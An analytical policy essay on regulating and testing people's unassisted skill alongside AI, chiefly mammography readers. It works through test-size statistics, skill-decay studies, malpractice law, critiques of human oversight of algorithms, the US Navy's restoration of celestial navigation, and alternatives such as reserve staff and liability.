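A rule can specify unassisted skill well for short, repeatable tasks in which an examiner can switch off the relevant aids and measure the result. Examples include flying an approach, reading a mammogram, and inspecting vials or aircraft parts for defects. Regulators may still disagree about the pass mark, but everyone would understand what the number means.

A rule can partly specify unassisted skill in benefit decisions, contract review and much programming. It can set a sample of tasks and list the forbidden aids, and hidden tests can check whether a small piece of software works correctly. For benefit decisions and contracts, the standard depends on reviewers' judgement, and closed files leave out the witness or client who might have changed the outcome. Such a test can identify someone who can no longer do the work at all, but it is much less suitable for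 ranking competent people or for ending the career of someone just below the pass mark.

A rule cannot specify unassisted skill in work such as advising a minister or directing research, where choosing the problem is part of the job, results may take years to appear, and AI can contribute at every stage. A law could still require people in these jobs to record their own view before consulting the AI, or to do some of their work without it. Such a law would regulate how they work but would not measure how well they could work alone.

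## How large must a test be, and how often must it be repeated?

A regulator that required each mammogram reader to read 60 test cases a year would have to justify both the number of cases and the yearly interval. The number of cases can mostly be calculated. The interval depends on how quickly people lose the skill, which can be estimated only roughly from existing research.

### Luck in a short test

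A test with ten cases and a pass mark of nine is close to the format of the American test for readers of cervical smears. A reader who is right 95% of the time has about a 59.9% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting every case right and about a 31.5% chance (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) of making exactly one mistake, so her chance of passing is about 91%. For a reader who is right only 80% of the time, the two chances are about 11% and 27%, which gives a 38% chance of passing.

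These figures come from the binomial distribution. If a reader has a chance p of getting each case right, her chance of exactly k right answers in n cases is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases she gets right. Adding up the results for every score from the pass mark to n gives her chance of passing. The table keeps the pass mark at 90% and changes the length of the test.

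| Reader's true accuracy | 10 cases | 20 cases | 60 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% pass | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 68% | 61% | 58% |
| 85% | 54% | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 3% | 0.6% |

The ten-case test wrongly fails 86 of every 1,000 readers who are right 95% of the time, while the 100-case test wrongly fails 11. Of every 1,000 readers who are right 80% of the time, the ten-case test passes 376 and the 100-case test passes 6. A longer test makes little difference for a reader whose accuracy is exactly 90%, because her chance of passing is close to 50% at any length.

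Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If readers had to get all ten cases right, only 11% of the 80% readers would pass, but 40% of the 95% readers would fail. With a pass mark of eight, 99% of the 95% readers would pass, but so would 68% of the 80% readers. A test with a 90% pass mark needs about 50 cases to pass at least 95% of the 95% readers and no more than 5% of the 80% readers. Separating 95% readers from 90% readers equally well takes about 300 cases.

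Retests also raise the odds of passing. A smear reader can take tests of 10, 10 and 20 slides before having to stop work, and this sequence protects good readers much better than it catches weak ones. If each slide were marked simply right or wrong, a reader who was right 80% of the time would have a 69% chance of passing at least one of the three tests, while one who was right 95% of the time would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of failing all three.

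High pass rates therefore provide little information about the weakest people. In 2025, 97% of the 8,535 people who took the smear test passed, according to CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*. On the same simplified scoring, about the same share would pass if everyone were right 97% of the time, or if 95% of them were right 99% of the time and the other 5% only 80% of the time. In the second case, roughly 160 of the weak readers would have passed.

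The formula assumes that every case is equally hard, but real slides vary in difficulty. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) cites a workshop in which 67% of participants correctly classified one low-grade slide, while 92% and 94% correctly classified two others in the same category. Suppose a reader with a 95% chance of classifying most slides correctly has only a two-thirds chance on some. One such slide in her set of ten cuts her chance of passing from 91% to 83%, and two cut it to 71%. The paper presents the views of professional bodies that opposed the test, but its proposal to try every slide on many readers first and give everyone sets of equal difficulty is sensible regardless of their motives.

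A test's size should be judged by the number of cases that test the ability in question. A set of 60 mammograms with 20 cancers tests a reader's ability to find cancer on only 20 cases. If she finds 17 of them, her score is 85%, but her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 64% to 95%. Setting separate pass marks for cancers and healthy women also makes her more likely to fail, because she must meet both. If both marks are 90%, a reader who is right 95% of the time on each kind of case would pass 88% of the time. With a single 90% mark for all 60 cases, she would pass 97% of the time.

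This arithmetic suits work in which each answer is right or wrong. A simulator measures a pilot's height and speed throughout an approach, so one approach can reveal more about the pilot's skill than one mammogram can about the skill of the person reading it, though only about flying in those conditions.

### Why routine work can't replace a test

A hospital can use the results of a reader's daily work instead of a test for common events, but not for rare ones. At an assumed six cancers per 1,000 scans, the 960 mammograms that an American doctor must read in two years contain about six cancers. If she finds five, her true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A doctor who normally finds 70% of cancers has a 42% chance of finding at least five of the six, and a doctor who normally finds 90% has an 11% chance of finding four or fewer.

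The assumption of six cancers in 960 mammograms is realistic. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that Danish readers found 1,475 cancers in 249,402 screenings, or 5.9 per 1,000. Another 558 were diagnosed between screenings. Including those would raise the assumed number from six to about eight, which is still far too few.

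Missed cancers are also hard to count. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) explained that a clinic often never learns that it wrongly cleared a woman, because she may go elsewhere next time. It estimated that fewer than 5% of American mammography facilities could link their results to a cancer registry, which is the only practical way to find nearly all of these women.

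The cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, avoids that problem but not the problem of small numbers. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* that it takes 2,770 mammograms to be 95% confident that a doctor with a typical American detection rate is above the bottom tenth of her peers. The average American doctor read 1,777 a year. For the recall rate, 120 mammograms were enough, because recalls are common.

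They then followed four radiologists for three years. In seven of the 12 yearly results, the detection rate was too uncertain to classify. Two of the four had a year in which they appeared to fall below a published minimum, but all four were clearly adequate once the researchers combined the three years. However, Burnside and colleagues acknowledge that a combined result reflects current skill less well. Good results from the first two years could hide a decline in the third.

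### Test sets with extra cancers

An enriched test set solves the problem of small numbers by including far more cancers than a reader would normally see. At six cancers per 1,000 scans, a reader would have to read more than 3,000 ordinary scans to see 20 cancers. British and Australian test sets include about 20 in 60 cases. However, people read scans differently when they expect to find cancer.

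Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared radiologists' performance in daily work and in a test. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of those 15 cancers. False alarms were more common in the session, at 27% against 20%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

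The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, and readers in both saw marks from older computer-aided detection software, so neither measured unassisted skill. Still, a reader who scores 88% on an enriched set may well find fewer cancers in her daily work. A regulator should compare test scores only with scores on similar sets. This kind of test also cannot detect a loss of attention that appears only during monotonous work, which is one possible explanation for the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study.

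False alarms deserve as much attention as missed cancers. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms found 84% of the cancers, compared with 85% for the routine readers, but they correctly cleared only 56% of the healthy women, compared with 66%. A test that counted only cancers would have missed this second difference, which may have come from being out of practice.

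Test scores also relate to later work in some unexpected ways. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers from two years before their first test set to two years after. Those who found more of the test cancers tended to improve their real detection rate (a correlation of 0.69), but so did those who wrongly flagged more healthy women. A measure of overall accuracy on the test had almost no predictive value. The readers who improved had started from a lower detection rate, so some of their gain may have been a return to normal after bad luck.

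Evans and colleagues suggest planting known cases in ordinary work as an audit. This would test people when they aren't expecting it, and a hospital could hide the AI's output on some of those cases. Planting many cancers would bring back the original problem. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task, and people found more of the real ones, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled. If a service planted only 20 cancers a year per reader, it would take a year to collect the results that a test set provides in a morning.

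### How quickly people lose skills

The best-known estimate of skill loss comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) reviews their findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People lost almost nothing within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, performance fell by 1.40 standard deviations (Tatel's own table gives 1.27). A fall of 1.40 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile.

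That is a big loss, but the long-term figure comes from only three results, and half of all the results covered a week or less. The losses in between are also uneven, averaging 1.52 standard deviations after one to two weeks but 0.65 after one to three months. People do not relearn a skill without practicing it, so the studies at each interval must have differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used.

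Tatel's own analysis is much larger and covers skills that involve movement. In the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. But in the dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results. An average like this can show that a five-year interval is risky for someone who never practises, but not whether 12 months is better than 18 for a particular task.

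Many studies have examined resuscitation, a skill that many people learn but few use. *The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* describes one that tested 205 medical students at different times after training. They retained 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. On those figures, a refresher every 18 to 24 months would keep people at about 70%.

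The interval between tests depends heavily on how strict the standard is, such as whether examiners count correct steps or require a pass. In *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, members of the public still performed more than 13 of 17 steps adequately three months after training, but only 11% passed the test. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between refreshers every three months and every six, and suggested that every six months may be enough.

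Most of these studies followed beginners, who probably forget faster than the experienced people a rule would cover. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) describes a comparison in which experienced surgeons kept most of a new keyhole technique for 18 months, while novices returned to their starting level within 6 to 18 months. But in an American study of doctors returning after time away, only 24% were ready to practise with little or no further education, and those who were older or had been away longer did worse. Main and Anderson found no consensus on how long someone can be away before a regulator should test them.

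Birdsong and colleagues wanted to test smear readers every five years instead of every year because they saw no evidence that readers' ability declines within a year. But they were writing about people who examine slides regularly, and their argument is much weaker when a machine does most of the searching. The studies of skill loss don't describe that situation either, since most of their participants had stopped using the skill or rarely used it. A radiologist who reads with AI still looks at mammograms all day, so she may lose skill much more slowly than someone who has stopped, or lose only the part that the software does for her.

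### Thinking and moving

Arthur and colleagues found that people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving, and 0.75 on physical ones. Wang's later meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller overall loss of 0.38 and no clear linear link between the loss and the length of the gap. According to Tatel, it also found that people did worse over time on mainly cognitive tasks and slightly better on mainly physical ones.

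In several medical studies, by contrast, practical skill seems to have faded faster than knowledge. In *Orthopaedic residents demonstrate retention of point of care ultrasound knowledge*, surgeons in training dropped from 79% to 66% on the practical examination six months after an ultrasound course. Their written score fell from 84% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, practical scores fell within two months while knowledge scores rose. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, however, doctors learning a heart ultrasound could still obtain the three core images after six months, but had trouble naming them and recalling how to adjust the probe.

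These results conflict less than they appear to, because "cognitive" covers both knowing a fact and making a difficult judgement. A written examination mostly tests facts, so it would be a poor way to find out whether a radiologist can still spot a tumour. The few studies of reading images disagree with each other. Japanese nurse practitioners scored 72.6 out of 100 for interpreting ultrasound images just after a course and 71.8 four months later, according to *Effectiveness of point of care ultrasound (POCUS) simulation course and skills retention*. In *Visual cueing and adaptive learning for teaching thyroid eye disease diagnostic assessment*, eye doctors in training scored 10 to 13 percentage points lower on a delayed test than on an immediate one. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that thinking skills need more frequent tests than manual ones.

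### A hypothetical interval

An invented example shows how a regulator could turn a rate of decay into an interval. Suppose a reader's unassisted accuracy is 92% when she starts using AI, and without practice it decays exponentially towards 60%. After t months it is

accuracy = 60 + 32 × e^(−t/36)

The 36 is the time constant in months, so after three years she has lost about 63% of the 32 points she could lose. If the standard is 85%, her score falls to it when 32 × e^(−t/36) = 25, which gives t = 36 × ln(32/25), or about nine months.

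None of these numbers comes from a study of people working with AI, and small changes to them move the answer a long way.

| Change to the example | Months until she falls below the standard |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Time constant of 12 months | 3 |
| Time constant of 60 months | 15 |
| Starting accuracy of 88% | 4 |
| Standard of 80% | 17 |
| Decay towards 80%, not 60% | 32 |
| Decay towards 85% or higher | Never |

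The time constant of 36 months may be too long. If she lost half of the 32 points in 6.5 months, the average for accuracy in Tatel's analysis, she would fall below the standard in a little over two months. If her daily work with AI preserved most of her skill, she might never fall below it. A regulator could narrow this range by testing a sample of readers without AI every few months for two or three years before setting the interval between tests.

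In the original example, she would be at 83% after a year. She would still pass a yearly test of 60 cases with a pass mark of 51, or 85%, 42% of the time. After two years she would be at 76% and would pass only 7% of the time. A regulator who wants to catch small losses early therefore needs a longer test as well as a shorter interval. If a loss of two points for a few months is tolerable, a yearly test of 60 cases is reasonable.

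### What testing costs in staff time

Readers work more slowly in a test than in a clinic. Evans and colleagues' radiologists took about three hours to read 100 cases, or 1.8 minutes each. In *Take a break*, 45 British readers averaged 106 minutes for 40 cases of 3D mammography, or about 2.6 minutes each. In routine work, readers in the British programme read ordinary mammograms from about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*.

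At 1.8 minutes a case, a 60-case test takes a little under two hours. A reader who does the British minimum of 5,000 readings a year spends about 42 hours on them at routine speed, so one test a year would add less than 5% to that time. For a service with ten such readers, one test each would take about 20 hours in total, including some time for feedback. If AI cut their 50,000 annual readings by 32%, as in the NHS study of AI as a second reader, it would save about 133 hours. Testing each reader once a year would use about 15% of that saving, and testing them four times would use about 60%.

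A test precise enough to separate readers who find 95% of cancers from those who find 90% needs about 300 cancers. If two-thirds of the set were healthy women, as in the British sets, each reader would have to read 900 cases, which would take 27 hours. It would be quicker to give everyone 60 cases and give a second set of 60 only to those who fail. With a 90% pass mark on all 60 cases, a reader who judges 95% of cases correctly would fail both sets less than once in 1,000 times, and one who judges 80% correctly would pass at least one set about 6% of the time. Few readers would need the second set, so it would add little to the total reading time, although somebody would still have to find, check and regularly replace the cases.

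## Should the law require unassisted skill where AI performs better?

Testing readers takes staff time, and having them practise on real patients without AI may delay diagnosis for some of those patients. The Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it, and British trials reported in 2026 found about 10% more. These trials compared people using AI with people not using it, so they don't show how the software would perform with nobody checking it.

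A human check may lower the AI's accuracy. The survey of studies that Wilson and colleagues cite also found that combining people with AI made results worse where the AI outperformed the people and improved them where it did not. This is an average over many tasks, so screening may be an exception, but it is a reason not to require a person to take part in every decision. Requiring people to stay able to do the work is easier to defend, because it needn't give them a say in each case.

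### Reasons to keep the skill

Even software that outperforms every radiologist can't be used when the hospital's network is down. Screening can wait a day, but if a regulator withdrew the software for three months, a service that relied on it to screen 100,000 women a year would have 25,000 waiting.

People can also catch errors that the AI repeats everywhere it is used. If one product misreads a certain kind of tumour, every hospital that uses it will tend to miss that tumour, whereas a hundred radiologists are less likely to all miss it. Any of them could expose the problem if she forms her own view before seeing the AI's. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software missed when they worked with it than when they worked without it.

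Finally, someone has to train future experts and correct future AI systems. When a new type of scanner produces images unlike those the old software was trained on, developers may need people who can read the new images to create training data.

### How malpractice law could displace the doctor

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that the law could cause the loss of these experts. American doctors are liable for negligence if they fall below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, courts will expect doctors to use it, and a hospital that relies on people alone will risk being sued.

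The doctor may still be present, but she will have good reason to defer to the software. If she overrules it and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can point to its better record, whereas following it gives her an easy defence even when it is wrong. Hospitals and insurers will notice that they are paying for doctors who almost never disagree with the software, and will employ fewer. Fewer students will then choose the specialty, and those who do will get less practice.

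Froomkin and colleagues fear that medical errors would then go uncorrected. Suppose the software consistently classifies a certain pattern as harmless. Doctors act on that classification, and the results go into the data used to train the next version, which includes no cases in which someone tried a different diagnosis. The danger is greater if AI also chooses the treatment. They argue that the market is unlikely to prevent this, because AI companies would have to employ skilled doctors during the years between one generation of scanners and the next, and find them practice when patients preferred the machine.

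They propose setting the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. Overruling the AI would no longer be negligent in itself, though the doctor would still have to justify her decision. They also considered protecting doctors who overrule the AI unless they are grossly negligent, but thought this would encourage too many overrides. They concede that their remedy is expensive, that it could put care out of some patients' reach, and that it has "more than enough of a whiff of the Luddite". They don't expect it to be permanent.

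Each step of the argument has critics. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have a duty to use or rely on AI only where their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge when to trust it. On that view, better statistical performance alone would not justify displacing the doctor. A short comment on the paper from Equitable Growth questions the closed loop, since doctors still judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. This objection is strong in breast screening, where biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the software's mistakes, but weaker for conditions where no later test can settle the diagnosis.

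Froomkin and colleagues' standard would keep a doctor employed and give her a reason to think, but it would not preserve her unassisted skill unless "meaningful" review includes forming her own opinion first. Without that requirement, she could review every AI reading conscientiously for twenty years and never read an image alone.

### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they require people to oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they can't. Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and then blame the staff who failed to catch the errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of the experiments behind his doubts about human oversight, in which Green and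 Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval through a public, democratic process. American policymakers, by contrast, are quickly making a human in the loop their default safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

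Requiring overseers to be skilled does not fully answer Green's objection. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were experienced, and the software still misled them. A law that required only skill might not prevent such errors, and might just shift the blame for them to a better-qualified person.

Other researchers treat the failures as a design problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents oversight as one layer of a larger risk-management system and proposes judging it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm that people cause by intervening. *Data Governance* lists conditions for success: overseers must know they may overrule the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that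 researchers have neglected the design of the overseer's job.

These replies are reasonable, but they are proposals for making oversight work. An agency that adopts them still has to find out whether its own staff catch more errors, which is very close to what Green asks for.

His critique applies less directly to people who take over when the AI is off, since they aren't overseeing anything. But a fallback that exists only on paper can legitimise a tool in much the same way. A hospital board might approve risky software because the radiologists "can always take over", although nobody has checked for years whether they can.

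### What practice costs patients

Suppose a service screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 600 have cancer. Its readers find 90% of cancers with AI and 85% without it, and the service has them read a random 5% of scans without AI. Those 5,000 scans include about 30 cancers. With AI the readers would find 27 of them, and without it 25.5, so the practice costs about 1.5 missed cancers a year:

100,000 × 0.006 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.5

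The service would miss about 60 cancers anyway, so this is a small increase. But the people who bear it did not choose to, and they benefit only if the AI later fails when they need it.

A gap of five percentage points may also be too small. In the Swedish trial, the gap was 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, so reading 5,000 women's scans without AI would find about seven fewer cancers, although some of those might have grown too slowly to cause harm. The benefit is modest because readers would get very little practice at finding cancer. If the service has 20 readers, each gets 250 unassisted scans a year, with one or two cancers among them.

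Human-first reading avoids most of these extra missed cancers. The reader examines the scan with the software's output hidden and records her decision. She then sees the output and can change her mind. If this second look recovers 80% of the cancers she would have missed only because she lacked the AI's output, the number of extra missed cancers falls from 1.5 to 0.3. Alternatively, the service could read 25% of its scans this way with the same number of extra missed cancers as before, 1.5. Each of the 20 readers would then get 1,250 scans and seven or eight cancers to practise on.

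The 80% is an assumption. Readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the software has correctly flagged, as they did in the double-reading study, so a service would be wise to send disagreements to a third person. Readers who examine the images before seeing the software's output might also find some cancers they would otherwise miss, as long as they don't abandon a correct finding because the software has marked nothing. Green himself cites evidence for having people decide before they see the algorithm's answer.

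The remaining burden is mainly time. A person who already reads every scan needs only a little longer for the second look, but if AI has replaced her, the whole reading is extra work. At routine speed, 20 people would together spend about 42 hours a year on 5,000 extra readings, or about 208 hours on 25,000.

Some work doesn't allow this order. Colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is moving the camera. To complete an examination without the AI and then check it against the AI, she would have to keep the patient longer or have a colleague watch the software's screen. Deciding a benefit claim first could take hours of reading, which would remove most of the reason for buying the AI.

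### A skill the US Navy dropped and restored

Opponents can also object that such rules preserve skills nobody will need. Sometimes this will be true, as Chehade's surgeons found with open operations. The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation shows how hard it is to predict which skills will be needed.

Celestial navigators work out a ship's position from the angles of the sun, moon, planets and stars. GPS is faster and far more precise, and the Navy ended its fleet training in the older method in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). It brought the training back in 2011 for navigators and assistant navigators on surface warships, Ocean Navigator reports, and in 2015 the Naval Academy resumed teaching it to all its students. GPS was still as accurate as before, but officials had become more worried that an enemy could jam or hack it. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015)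 notes that electrical and satellite faults could also cause a failure, and that cyberattack is not the most likely cause.

The Navy did not try to make everyone an expert. The academy's students got three hours of classroom instruction, and some practised on summer cruises. People training as ships' navigators take a full course in navigation with and without electronics, and the Navy lengthened that course from five weeks to seven after 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*.

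Getting people to practise proved harder than restoring the lessons. Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. Walter O'Donnell, who teaches the navigators' course, asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half had. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that most admitted it was the first part of the job they dropped when they had paperwork to do. The Navy now also requires ships to practise whenever they cross open ocean.

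O'Donnell and Chlaupek describe how much work serious practice takes. In February 2022 they took the USS *Essex* from Hawaii to California, more than 1,800 nautical miles in five days, without electronic navigation on the bridge. The ship was five miles off its track on the first day and within two miles after that. Calculating by hand took three to four hours a day, and both were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day.

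The exercise was safe because the ship still had GPS. Sailors in another room tracked its true position and were to warn the navigator if it strayed more than ten miles, but the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* confirms that the bridge team never saw that position. Human-first reading uses the same arrangement: the person works unaided, and the machine is there to catch a serious mistake. The voyage doesn't show that an ordinary crew could cope with a sudden GPS failure, because this crew had months of preparation and an expert instructor on board.

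Celestial navigation was also relatively easy to bring back, because textbooks set out the method. Reading mammograms depends much more on having seen thousands of images and on experts who can point out what a beginner has missed. If a health service let that skill lapse for a generation, a new course would not be enough to restore it.

### Alternatives to universal skill

A law can protect against failures without requiring everyone to practise without AI on real cases. The options differ in who pays.

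| Arrangement | What it offers | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone practises on real cases without AI | Skill throughout the staff | Worse results in those cases | The people served |
| Human first, AI second | Skill and an independent check | Extra time, and unsuitable for some live work | Mostly the employer |
| Certified reserve | People who can take over and teach | Too few for a long failure | The employer, taxpayers, or patients if a tax on AI raises prices |
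| Second independent AI | A check on every case | Errors and outages that both systems share | The employer, in fees |
| Organisational duty | Freedom to choose the best method | Easy to neglect without inspection | The employer, and the regulator that inspects it |
| Liability and insurance | A financial reason to keep the skill | Acts mainly after harm | The provider or hospital, then its customers; the victim if neither can pay |

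Froomkin and colleagues liked the idea of a reserve for radiology, funded by a tax on medical AI, but thought it would be hard to decide how many people it needed. Its members would monitor the software, create training data, do research and respond to emergencies.

A screening service that sees 100,000 people a year receives about 1,900 scans a week. If the AI failed, four reserve readers could read every scan once by each working about four hours a week. If those four also shared the 5% of scans normally read without AI, each would read 1,250 a year, five times as many as if 20 readers shared them, with the same 1.5 missed cancers. Human-first reading would reduce the harm further. But in a failure lasting a year, each would have to read 25,000 scans, far above the range in which the Norwegian researchers found the best results. The service would need a plan for recruiting more readers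 well before then.

A reserve of people who can work without AI suits work that can wait or move to another building. It doesn't help a patient whose doctor loses the software during a colonoscopy, so every doctor who performs that procedure needs enough skill to finish it safely without the software. Every pilot also needs a minimum level of unassisted skill.

A second AI could check every case without tiring, but its value depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose each system misses 10% of the 600 cancers. If their errors are independent, both will miss about six. If the second system also misses half of the first's 60, both will miss 30. Froomkin and colleagues compare the idea to hurricane forecasting, where combining several models gives the best forecasts. They doubt that the market would support enough competing companies, because firms guard their medical data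 and the firm with the best supply of data may win most customers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) draws on 2025 research into errors that AI models share, and treats a checker built on the same underlying model as a weaker safeguard. Two systems that run on the same hospital network can also fail at the same time.

A duty on the organisation, like the AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers, lets an employer combine these methods. The employer could keep a reserve of skilled staff for screening and train everyone for colonoscopy. A small clinic would pay more per patient than a large hospital, so it might need to share a reserve with its neighbours. Managers at the Department of Veterans Affairs left thousands of staff untested, which suggests that an outside body should check that employers have the required staff and that those staff can do the work.

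Liability could give employers a reason to keep skilled people without a detailed rule. Bauer proposes that firms selling AI-assisted expert work promise to pay if the work fails, in some cases more than the customer lost. A customer can't tell from a polished report whether anyone at the firm could have fixed a bad one, but a firm without such people would find the promise expensive to keep. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, supports his proposal with a mathematical model rather than evidence from real contracts. He knows of no court that has accepted preserving professional skill as a reason to enforce payments above the loss.

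The firm's promise is also worth only as much as the firm can pay. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In Bauer's model, these exclusions leave some firms with only their own capital. Insurance would do more to preserve skill if insurers tested how well a firm's staff can work without the AI before setting its premium, since a firm that is fully covered without checks has little reason to keep its people in practice.
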